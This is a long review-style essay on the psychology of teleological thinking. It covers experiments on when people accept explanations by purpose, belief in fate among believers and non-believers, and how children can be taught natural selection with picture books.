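- **Unknowing.** Tourists prefer the large caves because of the echo. Sally doesn't realize this, but she notices that the large caves are popular and enlarges the rest.
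- **Accident.** Sally enlarges the caves by mistake while making them safer, and the tourists love the echoes.

People then judged several answers to the question "Why are Sally's caves large?" The answer that cited a purpose was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." Other answers were that Sally wanted large caves, that she had enlarged them, and that she dislikes sandwiches.

In the design and unknowing versions, the echo helped make the caves large. If large caves had been silent, tourists would not have preferred them and Sally would have left them alone. In the accident version, the echo had no effect on their size. The causal account therefore predicts that people will accept the explanation by purpose in the first two versions and reject it in the last.

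Thirty-six Harvard undergraduates read stories of this kind about natural things, artifacts and animals' bodies. Overall, they accepted the purpose 86% of the time in the design versions, 50% in the unknowing versions and 17% in the accident versions. Whether the story was about a cave, a satellite dish or a cat's ears made no reliable difference. So adults don't seem to reject purposes for rocks simply because rocks are natural. But a person had altered the object in every story, which made even the caves partly artificial.

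The 50% needed explaining, because the echo was just as much a cause when Sally didn't know about it. To check whether people had missed this, Lombrozo and Carey told 32 students in a second experiment about Fred, a genetic engineer who gives his weed-eating gophers pointy claws because those gophers sell best. Fred doesn't realize that customers like the claws because they damage weed roots. The students agreed 81% of the time that Fred probably wouldn't have chosen pointy claws if they didn't damage roots. Yet they accepted the damage to roots as an explanation only 53% of the time, so many understood that the function was a cause and still rejected the explanation.

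Contrary to what the agency account would suggest, these students didn't seem to require somebody to have intended the function. The third experiment tested this with lemurs whose large eyes help them catch bugs in dim light. It found that 78% of the participants accepted the purpose when anthropologists had bred the lemurs for large eyes, and 94% accepted it when natural selection had produced the eyes. Nobody who read about natural selection said that the lemurs had large eyes because the anthropologists, or the lemurs, wanted them. Lombrozo and Carey note, however, that some people misunderstand natural selection as intentional, and others may just have heard such explanations before.

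Natural selection and deliberate design are familiar processes, while Sally's luck with the echoes is unusual. In the fourth experiment, 58% of people who read a single story of the unknowing kind, such as the one about Fred's gophers, accepted the purpose. Acceptance was 81% among people who first read two similar stories, in which Fred had also chosen gophers with large noses and high metabolisms because they sold well. Reading several accident stories did not have the same effect, so repeating functions can't by itself explain the rise. People seem to want the function to have been a cause, and many also want the process to follow a general pattern.

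A fifth experiment gave weaker support for this. People who had accepted the purpose in one unknowing story rated the plausibility of a similar story at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.5 for people who had rejected it. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

### Explanation for Export

Lombrozo and Carey propose that the point of an explanation is to give people information they can use to predict or change other cases. They call this *Explanation for Export*. For example, a forest fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but people explain it by the campfire somebody left burning. Oxygen is nearly always present, so mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict or prevent the next fire.

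Mentioning the echoes is useful when Sally knows about them, because people often alter things to get an effect they want. If she doesn't know about them, they are little help in predicting what the next park owner will do. They help more once you have seen that owners like her reliably copy whatever is popular, which is roughly what the extra stories about Fred showed.

The proposal explains the results, but Lombrozo and Carey developed it after seeing them, so it needs separate tests. The wording of the answers is also a problem. "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" can be read as simply stating a cause, so some people who accepted it in the unknowing story might have rejected "so that they would echo", which sounds more like a claim about what Sally intended.

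### The aye-aye's finger

Lombrozo and Carey told people the history of each thing being explained, but someone who reads that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe usually has to guess that history. Liquin and Lombrozo think people judge such sentences partly by *structure-function fit*, or how well a thing's form suits the proposed use.

The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, has a long, thin middle finger. Biologists say that the finger is for pulling grubs out of wood, but according to a local legend, the animal uses it to cut the arteries of sleeping people. A long, thin finger would suit either job, which helps make both explanations seem plausible. But "Animals grow fur because they need to smell things" sounds wrong at once, because fur is no use for smelling.

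A good fit between form and function is a sensible clue to purpose, since a form that suits a job very well is often not an accident. But the clue can mislead people. Noses hold up spectacles well, for example, but they don't exist for that purpose. Using the clue doesn't require much knowledge, and two-year-olds can already draw conclusions from how well a form suits a function.

Liquin and Lombrozo tested the idea in five experiments with 852 people. In the first two, people judged explanations of the features of imaginary animals, such as the large paws of "yugrens". They usually preferred explanations that described natural selection in more detail, but this preference was weaker when the explanations also named a function, such as balancing on rocky ground. Saying only that a feature "serves an important function" also weakened the preference somewhat.

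In the third experiment, people also rated how well each feature suited its function. Some pairs were poor matches, such as large paws for detecting predators. These ratings accounted for 23% of the variation in which explanation people preferred. They predicted this preference better than ratings of five other qualities, including how important the function was for survival.

The fourth experiment replaced the features with nonsense, such as "dorastic mintels" for blending in with the surroundings. Nobody could know whether dorastic mintels are good camouflage, but people's ratings of fit still predicted which explanations they preferred. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that each person imagined a suitable body part. Alternatively, people may have liked an explanation for some other reason and then rated the fit to match, which would be a problem for the fit account.

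### Fit under time pressure

The fifth experiment applied the idea to the unwarranted purposes in Kelemen's studies. In it, 171 adults judged 30 test sentences and 70 control sentences, and 77 of the adults had 4.2 seconds for each sentence. Afterward, with no time limit, all the adults rated how well the thing in each test sentence fit its stated purpose, on a seven-point scale. For example, they rated how well the Earth's ozone layer fits "the function of protecting the Earth from UV light".

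People accepted 52% of the unwarranted purposes overall, and they were more likely to accept those they thought fit well. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 among hurried people and 2.1 among unhurried people. An unhurried person with an even chance of accepting one sentence would have about a 67% chance of accepting another that she rated one point higher. The effect of fit was about the same for sentences about living and nonliving things.

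Time pressure made people accept more unwarranted explanations by purpose, as in most earlier studies. But it also increased errors on the control sentences by a comparable amount, from 10% to 20%. Liquin and Lombrozo compared the two increases using odds, the scale less favorable to Kelemen's claim that haste especially affects judgments about purpose. Their participants also made more mistakes on the controls than those in earlier studies, perhaps because they had less practice and no breaks.

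Surprisingly, fit mattered more to people who had plenty of time than to people who were hurried. If good fit produced a quick first impression that people later corrected, it should have mattered more under time pressure. Perhaps judging fit takes some effort, or perhaps hurried people made so many random mistakes that the relationship looked weaker. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that fit works mainly as a snap judgment.

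The ratings of fit may again have followed from the judgments instead of causing them. Someone who already believes the ozone layer is there to protect us will naturally say it suits that function well. Liquin and Lombrozo reply that time pressure changed which sentences people accepted but not how they later rated the fit. If people had based their ratings on their earlier answers, the hurried group's ratings should have been higher. This is a good reply, but a longstanding belief in natural purposes could still affect both the judgments and the ratings.

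### Cars are for driving, not for parking

People also need more than a good fit before they say what a thing is for. Psychologists call sentences like "teeth are for chewing" *teleological generics*, because they give the purpose of a whole kind of thing. A wisdom tooth that never chews doesn't make the sentence false.

Joanna Korman and Sangeet Khemlani, in *Teleological generics* (2020), point out that "cars are for driving" sounds true while "cars are for parking" sounds false, even though people park their cars as often as they drive them. They argue that people accept such a sentence when the activity is part of what makes something that kind of thing. Driving is part of what makes something a car, while parking is only something people have to do because they drive. Their experiments supported this. The idea applies most easily to "for" sentences, which need not explain how a thing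 came to be, as with the straws that became wind chimes.

### Where the accounts disagree

Lombrozo and Carey's stories test the fit account, although it was proposed later. The table shows what each account predicts if people rely on it alone, and how often people accepted the purpose. The figures for the caves include the matching stories about other things.

| Story | Agency | Fit | Causal | Accepted |
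|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally enlarges the caves for their echoes | Accept | Accept | Accept | 86% |
| Sally enlarges them without knowing about the echoes | Reject | Accept | Accept | 50% |
| Sally enlarges them by accident | Reject | Accept | Reject | 17% |
| Natural selection gives lemurs large eyes | Reject | Accept | Accept | 94% |

Large caves suit echoes equally well in all three versions, so fit can't explain why acceptance fell from 86% to 17%. The agency account doesn't easily explain the lemur results, unless people imagined a God or Nature directing natural selection, and nobody asked them whether they did. The causal account explains the results best, if it includes the preference for general patterns.

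But these people knew the history. When people have to guess it, the causal account must also explain how they guess, and the other two accounts suggest possible ways. A person may infer that a thing exists because of its use from how well it suits that use, which is close to what Liquin and Lombrozo propose. Or she may already believe that Nature provides for animals, and see trees producing oxygen as an example of this. But Roberts's results suggest that such a belief matters only when the two parts of the sentence are causally related.

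None of these studies tested fit and agency against each other. Liquin and Lombrozo measured both in the same people but analyzed beliefs about God and Nature separately from fit. A combined analysis could show whether people who believe in a powerful Nature accept more purposes because they see better fit, or accept more even when they rate the fit no higher than others do. Researchers could also describe unfamiliar natural features, vary how well each suits a use, and tell only some participants what formed it. If people use fit to guess a feature's history, fit should matter much less to those who were told that history.

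## Do people see purpose in the events of their lives?

In April 2013, James Costello was watching the Boston Marathon when bombs exploded near the finish line and severely burned his arms and legs. During months of surgery and rehabilitation, he grew close to one of his nurses, and they soon became engaged. He wrote on Facebook that he finally understood that the bombing had happened to him so that he could meet her. The psychologists Konika Banerjee and Paul Bloom tell this story in a *New York Times* essay.

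Costello's explanation has the same form as "rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch on them", but it is about a single event, which changes what could make it true. Natural selection can give wings a purpose that nobody intended, because earlier wings affected which birds had offspring. One man's injury has no earlier copies, so his engagement can explain it only if someone or something foresaw the engagement and arranged the injury. The explanation implies a plan, and when the supposed purpose is to teach somebody a lesson, it also implies a message.

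Costello may have meant less than this. People often look for the good that came out of a misfortune, and they may say "why it happened" when they mean what came of it.

### Fate without God

To test whether only people who believe in God see a plan behind events, Banerjee and Bloom (2014), in *Why did this happen to me?*, compared believers and non-believers in three studies. In one, they told 100 people that many people think significant life events "are meant to be", happen for a reason and follow an underlying order, and asked whether they believed in fate in this sense. In another, people described the most significant event of their last five years and said why they thought it happened. The table gives the results, as reported in Deseret News' *When it comes to fate, even non-believers believe* (2014).

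| | Believe in God | Do not believe in God |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in fate to some degree | 85% | 54% |
| Neutral about fate | 13% | 6% |
| Deny fate | 2% | 40% |
| Saw fate at work in their own event (separate study) | 53% | 24% |

The 54% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Judging from the exact percentages, only about 35 non-believers answered, 19 of whom believed in fate, so the true share could plausibly be between 38% and 70%. The definition of fate was also easy to agree with. An atheist who thinks the laws of physics determine everything could accept an "underlying order", and a "reason" can be an ordinary cause.

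But that can't explain all of the answers. Between 33% and 53% of the non-religious people described fate as a force with aims, though most of them also said it was just a fact about the universe. The 24% is probably the better guide to how often non-believers think this way, because those people were explaining real events in their own words.

Many non-believers in America grew up among believers. To see whether this matters, the psychologists Bethany Heywood and Jesse Bering interviewed atheists and religious people in the United States and in Britain, which is much less religious. According to ProSocial World's *Meant to be*, the two countries hardly differed. Religious people saw purpose in their lives more often, but some atheists did too. One who had lost a job that day reported thinking that "maybe this is meant to happen", so that a better one could come along. This person noticed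 the thought without endorsing it, much as Kelemen's coexistence account would predict. But many people in Britain also say that things are meant to be, and an atheist could have picked up the phrase from them.

### Signs and lessons for children

In *Everything Happens for a Reason*, Banerjee and Bloom (2014) asked 80 children aged five to seven, 72 aged eight to ten, and 91 adults to choose between explanations of significant life events. Some explanations gave a purpose, such as sending a sign or teaching a lesson. The youngest children preferred these, and the preference was weaker in older children. In their essay, Banerjee and Bloom add that the preference didn't depend on how much religion children were exposed to at home, and that even those exposed to none showed it.

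Children also meet ideas about fate outside religion, in stories and in what adults say to comfort them. The children also chose between explanations that an adult had written. As with the pointy rocks, their choices show that they find a purpose plausible, but not that it is the first explanation they think of.

The two psychologists later tested whether children expect life to reward good behavior. They concluded that children do, whether or not their families are religious, according to the British Psychological Society's *Children as young as four believe in karma*. However, one of the experiments had only 20 children.

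### Thinking about other minds

Banerjee and Bloom trace all this to *mentalizing*, which means working out what others believe, want or intend. In their view, which is close to Kelemen's theory about rocks and clouds, people are so used to explaining behavior by intentions that they also look for intentions behind events. In their studies, people who scored higher on mentalizing believed more in fate and more often saw a purpose in their own lives. So did highly paranoid people, who worry a lot about what others are secretly planning.

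If the idea is right, people who mentalize less should see less purpose. Heywood and Bering tested this with 27 people who had Asperger's syndrome, now considered a form of autism. Scientific American's *People with Asperger's less likely to see purpose behind the events* describes the results, which they presented on a conference poster. When asked why an illness or an important meeting had happened, the people with Asperger's were less likely than 34 non-autistic adults to say that it was meant to be or that God had a hand in it. They more often named a natural cause, such as a virus, or described the event again.

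Autistic people also tend to believe less in a personal God, which might have produced this difference. Heywood and Bering therefore also compared the autistic participants with 34 non-autistic atheists. The atheists often said things like "there is no reason why; things just happen", while the autistic participants seldom did. Heywood and Bering interpret this to mean that the atheists had thought of a purpose and then rejected it, while the autistic participants had never thought of one.

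The atheists' answers suggest that they took "why" as a question about purpose, but a person can recognize such a question without being inclined to see a purpose. An atheist can deny that God sent the rain, for example, without ever having suspected it. The autistic participants may reasonably have taken "why" to mean "how did this come about?" The comparison is interesting, but it is small and has more than one possible explanation.

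### From mentalizing to belief

In 2013 Aiyana Willard and Ara Norenzayan proposed a longer chain, in which people who mentalize more are more inclined toward *dualism*, the view that minds are separate from bodies, and toward explanations by purpose. These two inclinations, they proposed, make belief in God, the paranormal and a purpose in life more likely. They tested the chain with a *path model*, which uses the correlations among people's questionnaire scores to estimate how strongly each step predicts the next.

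White, Willard and colleagues tested a similar chain in *Cognitive pathways to belief in karma and belief in God* on a much larger scale, with 1,000 Canadians, 1,006 Indians, 1,244 Americans and 508 Buddhists in Singapore. They measured belief in the purpose of life events by agreement with three statements: that events happen for a reason, are predestined, and include signs and messages. The table shows how this agreement correlated with other scores.

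| Correlation with purpose in life events | Canada | India | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentalizing | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Belief in God | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Belief in karma | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Purpose in nature | 0.12 | 0.27 | not measured | not measured |

The link between mentalizing and seeing purpose in life events is modest but appeared in all four countries. Dualism didn't reliably predict belief in God in any of them once the model controlled for purpose, and neither did seeing purpose in nature in the two countries where White and colleagues measured it. Only purpose in life events connected mentalizing to belief in God, and the connection was weak. Multiplying the effects of the two steps shows that a person one standard deviation above average in mentalizing would be only 0.07 to 0.10 standard deviations higher in belief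 in God by this route.

Even that may be weak evidence of whether seeing purpose or believing in God came first. "Predestined" and "signs and messages" are close to religious ideas, so believers would naturally agree with them. When White and colleagues reversed the model, so that belief in God led to seeing purpose, it fitted worse in Canada, India and America but about equally well in Singapore. Americans who had seen more religion around them also saw more purpose in events (a correlation of 0.41). White and colleagues also cite several studies, including ones by Lindeman and colleagues and by Maij and colleagues, that conflict with parts of this general picture.

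White and colleagues asked people whether they try to see things from their friends' point of view, which measures willingness rather than skill. Davenport and Coley tested skill, using 20 stories in which students had to keep track of a character's false belief. The students' scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with how many unwarranted purposes they accepted, though these were purposes in nature, not in life events. So people who like to think about other minds may see somewhat more purpose in their lives, but there is little sign that being good at it has this effect.

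### Learning links that aren't there

Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, propose that some people see too much purpose because they learn too many connections between events. This rival account does not appeal to minds, at least at the start.

Their experiments used an effect called *blocking*, which Leon Kamin reported in 1969. Rats that had learned that a tone predicted a shock learned little about a light that later came on with the tone. The tone already predicted the shock, so the shock didn't surprise them, and animals learn mainly from surprises. In the human version, people play an allergist. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* gives the example of a patient who has an allergic reaction every time he eats bananas, and then has one after eating bananas and mushrooms together. Most people learn little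 about the mushrooms, but someone who blames them has learned a link that the evidence doesn't support.

Ongchoco and colleagues gave this task to 600 people in three experiments. In one version, participants first learned that if two foods each cause a reaction, eating them together causes a stronger one. They could then work out that the mushrooms were harmless, because adding them had made the reaction no worse. The researchers took this version to measure reasoning and the version without this lesson to measure simple association. Participants also rated whether one event had happened for the purpose of another, such as whether a power cut that forced you to do a big job by hand happened so that you would get a raise.

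People who failed to ignore the redundant food in the plain version saw more purpose in the events. Failures in the reasoning version were not reliably linked to seeing purpose once the analysis accounted for failures in the plain version. A computer model of each person's learning suggested that people who saw more purpose were also more surprised by outcomes they should have expected.

The effect seems small. If the published weights are in the original units, as they appear to be, a person who always blamed the redundant food would score only about 0.28 points higher on the five-point purpose scale than one who never did. The evidence that the two versions differ is also weak. The weights were fairly close in the second experiment (0.28 and 0.21) and differed greatly only in the third (0.28 and 0.03). Learning the extra rule there didn't make people any better at ignoring the redundant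 food, so it is doubtful that the two versions separated reasoning from association.

Someone who has learned to link the power cut to the raise must take a further step to think that it happened *for* the raise. Ongchoco and colleagues suggest that people take this step because causes bring agents to mind, and the agents we know best are people. If so, their account needs something like mentalizing after all. They didn't measure mentalizing, so they couldn't test whether spurious links matter more than a readiness to think about minds.

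A 2024 follow-up, *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, linked paranoia to poor learning about all the foods, and other delusion-like beliefs to a specific failure to ignore redundant ones. That failure may therefore not explain why paranoid people are especially likely to believe in fate.

### Accidents and blame

In their essay, Banerjee and Bloom warn that seeing a plan behind events can lead people to blame the victims of disease and crime. Davenport and Coley studied blame for accidents. They suspected that people who rely too much on purpose to explain things assume that outcomes are intended, and so condemn someone who causes harm by accident.

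In one story, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. In another version, she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Someone who judges by outcome would condemn her in the first case or excuse her in the second. Only about a third of the 157 students in the first experiment judged this way even once.

The short lesson on teleology was supposed to make students accept purposes more, but it made them accept purposes less. It also made students judge less by outcome, but only if they had to wait before answering. This seems to support the theory, but students who had read the lesson were no better than the others at saying what the woman had intended. If the lesson had worked by stopping people from reading intentions into outcomes, those answers should have changed. The lesson may just have made the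 students more careful.

The second experiment, with 134 adults, used a subtler prompt. Some participants judged sentences about purposes in nature before reading the stories and others afterward, but the order made no difference. People who accepted more purposes judged accidental harm less acceptable (a correlation of –0.25), but they were no more likely to want it punished or to excuse a failed attempt at harm.

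Davenport and Coley conclude that a bias toward purpose is unlikely to strongly influence such judgments. People may condemn the woman because they think she was careless with a mislabeled powder, even if they don't believe she meant to kill anyone. They also suggest that people can see purpose without intention, so an outcome might feel "destined" even to someone who knows that nobody intended it. This idea is reasonable and would fit atheists who believe in fate, but neither experiment tested whether the outcomes felt destined.

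### What is a virus for?

A pandemic is both a natural process and an event in people's lives. In their pandemic survey, Roberts and colleagues also asked people to predict cases and deaths and to give the lowest and highest plausible figures. People who accepted more purposes in nature, as measured by the short Teleological Beliefs Scale, predicted somewhat lower figures (a correlation of –0.16) and gave narrower ranges (–0.23). They also reported changing their behavior more, for example by avoiding company (0.22).

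Roberts and colleagues think a world with goals seems more predictable and less threatening. But a narrow range can also be a sign of overconfidence. People who did better on the reflection puzzles gave wider ranges and accepted fewer purposes. Controlling for puzzle scores weakens the link between accepting purposes and giving narrow ranges to about –0.17, so this kind of overconfidence is at most part of the explanation.

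Ascribing purposes to the virus itself was unrelated to the size of people's predictions or the width of their ranges, but it did correlate with changes in behavior (0.30). It correlated only 0.29 with ascribing purposes to nature. The statements were also about viruses in general, such as that their goal is to make people sick. Someone could agree with that without thinking that the pandemic came to teach humanity a lesson, or that a particular person caught the virus for a reason.

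### One tendency or two?

In White and colleagues' samples, people who saw more purpose in nature saw only slightly more in their own lives. The correlation was 0.12 in the Canadian sample and 0.27 in the Indian one. Unreliable questionnaires lower correlations, but correcting for this raises these only to about 0.15 and 0.35. If a single habit made people see purpose everywhere, the link should be stronger. Banerjee and Bloom also found a correlation, but it was mainly due to religious and paranormal beliefs, which encourage people to see both kinds of purpose. In adults, seeing purpose in events and seeing it in nature therefore look like two tendencies that overlap a little.

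Seeing purpose in nature and seeing purpose in life events could still have begun as a single tendency. Schools teach children where rain comes from, but not why one person falls ill and another meets a future spouse. Lessons might therefore weaken children's belief in purposes in nature and leave their belief in purposes in life events largely unchanged. If so, the two beliefs should be much more closely correlated in five-year-olds than in adults. Researchers could check this by asking the same children about pointy rocks and about a broken leg.

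## Why is natural selection mistaken for design?

Many of the purposes that children see in nature don't exist, but a purpose can correctly explain a biological trait. For example, a student might write that "polar bears have white fur in order to hide". Polar bears hunt seals, and the usual explanation is that white fur makes them hard to see against snow and ice. If that is right, the sentence meets Wright's condition, because bears have white fur partly as a result of what it does for them. But the student may have a different idea of how bears came to have white fur.

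Shtulman, Neal and Lindquist (2016), in *Children's Ability to Learn Evolutionary Explanations for Biological Adaptation*, taught natural selection as a story with five steps. For polar bears, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Variation.** By chance, a few cubs in a population of brown bears have paler fur than the rest.
2. **Survival.** Seals are slower to notice the paler bears on snow, so these bears eat better and live longer.
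3. **Reproduction.** Because they live longer, they have more cubs.
4. **Inheritance.** Their cubs tend to have pale fur too.
5. **Population change.** After many generations, nearly all the bears are white.

No bear changes color in this story. Only the proportion of pale bears changes, and it changes because pale bears are better hidden.

The sentence would be false if white fur had spread for some other reason. In a very small population, for instance, pale bears might have become the majority by luck. Their fur would still hide them, but that would not be why they had it.

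People often imagine that polar bears' fur turned white because snow covered the land and the bears needed to hide against it. But needing something doesn't produce it, and many species have died out for lack of something they needed. Even if a bear's fur turned white during its life, its cubs would not normally inherit the change. Other people imagine that God or Nature foresaw that the bears would have to hunt on snow and gave them white fur.

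Need and foresight are easy to confuse with natural selection because in all three, hiding helps explain the bears' white fur. But in natural selection the advantage of hiding matters only once some bears are already pale, whereas with need or foresight it matters before any bear is white.

### Two kinds of teleology

In *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, Kampourakis (2020) calls explanations based on foresight or need *design teleology*. The design is external if it comes from God or Nature, and internal if it comes from the animals' own needs or intentions. *Selection teleology* explains a feature by an advantage that led natural selection to favor it, which requires no intention.

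A believer in either kind of teleology could say that polar bears have white fur in order to hide. Kampourakis therefore argues that the misconception comes from what he calls the design stance, not from purpose language. He uses the term differently from Dennett, to mean an intuitive sense that the parts of living things are like the parts of a watch. A student can have this sense without being religious or thinking of a designer.

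If Kampourakis is right, researchers learn little by counting how often students use purpose language. A student who thinks bears turned white because they needed to will mark the statement that bears are white so they can hide as true, and so will a biologist. Researchers have to find out how the student thinks the bears became white.

Kampourakis suggests that teachers challenge the idea that animals have whatever they need by asking why dolphins have no gills. A student who believes this idea can easily explain why sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies. But she should also expect dolphins to have gills, since they live underwater and can drown. Natural selection explains dolphins' lungs better, because dolphins inherited them from ancestors that lived on land. Kampourakis leaves to future research whether this argument changes students' minds.

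He also suggests that it may be useful in teaching to assume that functions come from selection, although he knows that some do not. This is risky because a student who took the assumption too seriously could conclude that every useful feature spread because of its use.

### How students explain adaptations

Shtulman and his colleagues asked 96 children aged four to twelve and 30 undergraduates how animals came to have features their ancestors lacked, such as the panda's thumb. At some point in the interview, 52% of the children and 60% of the undergraduates explained a feature by need alone, as in "because they need to hold the bamboo". The animals simply grew the feature, according to 43% of the children and 17% of the undergraduates, while 19% of the children and none of the undergraduates credited God. The interviewers had just said that pandas have thumbs so that they can grab bamboo,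 which may have encouraged people to answer in terms of need.

Brown, Ronfard and Kelemen (2020), in *Teaching natural selection in early elementary classrooms*, examined the written answers of 220 American second and third graders. Some questions were about "orpeds", imaginary animals that ate fish. The fish moved to the bottom of a river, and over hundreds of years the orped population went from having mostly short arms to having mostly long ones. Before any teaching, 85% of the children expressed at least one misconception about such changes:

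| Misconception | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Animals changed from one form into the other | 55% |
| Animals grew the feature as they got older | 43% |
| The feature appeared because it was useful or necessary | 25% |
| Animals got the feature by trying | 3% |
| Nature, God or another agent gave them the feature | 1% |

Very few children mentioned anybody's intention, and more than half of the sample had misconceptions that involved no stated purpose. Brown and colleagues point out that a child who writes that the arms changed may assume, without saying so, that they did so in order to reach the fish. But judging by what the children wrote, their most common mistake was to look for a change in each animal instead of in the proportions of a population. This supports Kampourakis's view that the main problem isn't purpose language, but gives less support to his view that it is a sense of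 design.

*Essentialist* thinking, the assumption that all members of a species share an unchanging inner nature, may also contribute to the mistake. If all bears were basically alike, natural selection could not favor some over others, and the species could change only if every bear did. Thinking about purpose may strengthen this assumption. Emmons, Lees and Kelemen (2017), in *Young Children's Near and Far Transfer of the Basic Theory*, cite a finding that seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely to deny that animals of one species vary in a trait when they heard what the trait was useful for.

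The psychologist John Coley and the biologist Kimberly Tanner trace many misconceptions in biology to three habits: teleological thinking, essentialist thinking and *anthropocentric* thinking, or understanding other living things by comparison with people. They presented 137 undergraduates with six misconceptions, each linked to one of these habits, according to Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science*. One was that plants get their food from the soil. Of the 69 biology majors, 93% agreed with at least one misconception, compared with 98% of the 68 other students, a difference that Coley called "surprisingly small".

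Counting students who agreed with at least one statement can make the groups look more alike than they were. If every student in a group had the same chance of agreeing with each statement, these figures would mean the majors agreed with about 36% of the statements and the others with about 48%. The majors would still have many misconceptions, but their studies might have made more difference than the headline figures suggest. The figures also combine the three habits, so they don't show how many majors misunderstood purpose.

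Nielson, Pitt and colleagues (2025), including Coley and Tanner, found in *Spontaneous Anthropocentric Language Use in University Students' Explanations of Biological Concepts* that students who used more human-centered language in their own explanations agreed with more misconceptions. How much of this language they used depended on the topic, so a student's explanation of one topic may be a poor guide to how she thinks about another.

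Students' first answers can also be misleading. In *Student-Generated Questions as Opportunities for Sensemaking in Undergraduate Biology* (2026), researchers interviewed introductory biology students about natural selection. Many began by recalling earlier lessons and only later raised and worked through their own questions. A student who starts with "in order to hide" may just be repeating a phrase from school.

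### Teaching selection with a picture book

American science standards used to leave the full explanation of natural selection until students were about 13 to 18. Kelemen thought this delay gave mistaken explanations too long to take hold. So in *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention* (2014), Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues tried teaching natural selection to 28 five- and six-year-olds and 33 seven- and eight-year-olds.

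They wrote a ten-page book about "pilosas", imaginary mammals that eat insects with their trunks. Some have wide trunks and some have thin ones. When the climate changes, the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels that only thin trunks can reach. Pilosas with wide trunks go hungry, and they die or have few young. Before long, nearly all pilosas have thin trunks. They never say in the book that the animals needed thin trunks or got them for a purpose.

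The children answered questions about a different animal before hearing the story, and about the pilosas and another new animal afterward. Three months later, 44 of the 61 children returned and answered questions about the pilosas and yet another animal. To count as understanding selection, a child had to know the basic facts, explain the change in terms of which animals survived, and never suggest that individual animals had transformed themselves. The table shows the share of children who met all three criteria.

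| Test | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 11% | 42% |
| Pilosas, same day | 54% | 90% |
| New animal, same day | 43% | 79% |
| Pilosas, three months later | 43% | 87% |
| New animal, three months later | 43% | 87% |

These are large gains for ten minutes of reading, and they lasted. A second experiment used a more gradual story in which wide-trunked pilosas had fewer young over many generations. All 16 older children then used both survival and reproduction to explain the change in the pilosas and in a new animal. Of the 16 younger children, 13 understood selection in the pilosas, but only eight could apply it to the new animal.

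No comparison group answered the same questions without hearing the story, so the questions may have taught the children something. Each test had about ten questions, plus prompts such as "What happened next?", which may have led children through the steps. The animals always changed in a way that helped them get food, as the pilosas had.

Shtulman and his colleagues set a harder test, in which they told people two stories of selection and then asked how other animals had come to have certain features, some of which were for camouflage. They mostly relied on one question per feature. Children aged seven to twelve improved about as much as undergraduates, though they still mentioned only about three of ten possible principles across two answers. Children under seven barely improved, perhaps partly because some were only four.

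Learning about selection did not reliably reduce the children's other explanations. Children aged seven and over appealed to need in about 21% of their answers before the stories and 16% afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. Among undergraduates, the share fell from 44% to 22%. Many children therefore added selection to their earlier ideas without giving those up, as the coexistence account would predict.

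### From the laboratory to the classroom

The families in Kelemen's first studies were mostly white. In *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*, Emmons, Smith and Kelemen (2016) repeated the work in urban after-school programs with a more diverse group of children, who knew less biology at the start but gained about as much. In 2017, Emmons, Lees and Kelemen read two stories to a kindergarten class and a second-grade class. The second graders could apply natural selection to camouflage as well as feeding, both immediately and a month later, while the kindergartners mainly learned biological facts. Ronfard, Brown and colleagues (2021) used storybooks to teach how new species arise.

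In the study with orpeds, the children's own teachers read the pilosa story and had the class act out several generations of selection. The share of children who understood selection rose from 2% to 53%. The share with any misconception fell from 85% to 23%, and the share who gave an unwarranted purpose or need fell from 28% to 7%. The teachers tested the children within a few days, so the study shows only a short-term gain. Because there was no comparison class, some of that gain may have come from the acting.

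Children who began with mistaken ideas about purpose learned as much as children with other misconceptions, after the researchers adjusted for how many biological facts they knew. Those who mentioned purposes knew more facts at the start, answering 3.2 of six questions correctly on average, compared with 1.7 for the others. Thinking about purpose may even help children begin to learn about natural selection, since a child who sees that long arms help an orped eat already understands part of how it works.

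*Investigating Biological Evolution* (Puttick, Lacy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-lesson course for third graders that now includes the book. Before learning about the pilosas, pupils count the hairs on radish plants in photographs and graph the results to see how much members of one species vary. This is a sensible response to the evidence, because children who overlook variation can hardly understand selection. The article doesn't measure the lessons' effect. Researchers have mostly written their own tests, which makes it hard to compare methods. *Introducing CACIE* (2025) presents what its title calls the first conceptual assessment of children's ideas about evolution, which could make comparisons easier.

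### Should teachers avoid purpose language?

Kelemen's group deliberately kept purposes out of the pilosa book. Brown and her colleagues accept that "mammals have hearts in order to pump blood" is correct when it is shorthand for a history of selection, but they say students rarely mean it that way. If so, the class may misunderstand a teacher who uses "in order to" as shorthand, even if biologists would understand it.

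Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, replies that removing purposes from biology is neither feasible nor desirable, and a total ban can backfire. Purpose language is brief, helps biologists generalize about features that do the same job, and suggests new questions to investigate. Students will also keep meeting it, because biologists use it all the time. Kampourakis would say they use it correctly.

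The best evidence on wording comes from a 2013 experiment by Cristine Legare and her colleagues, which Shtulman and colleagues summarize. One group of children aged five to twelve heard that animals had *wanted* to change, another heard that they had *needed* to change, and a third heard only which animals had survived and had young. Those who heard about wanting remembered fewer principles of evolution than either of the other groups. Talking about wants seems to do more harm than talking about needs. But the children only had to repeat the explanations, which they could do correctly without understanding them.

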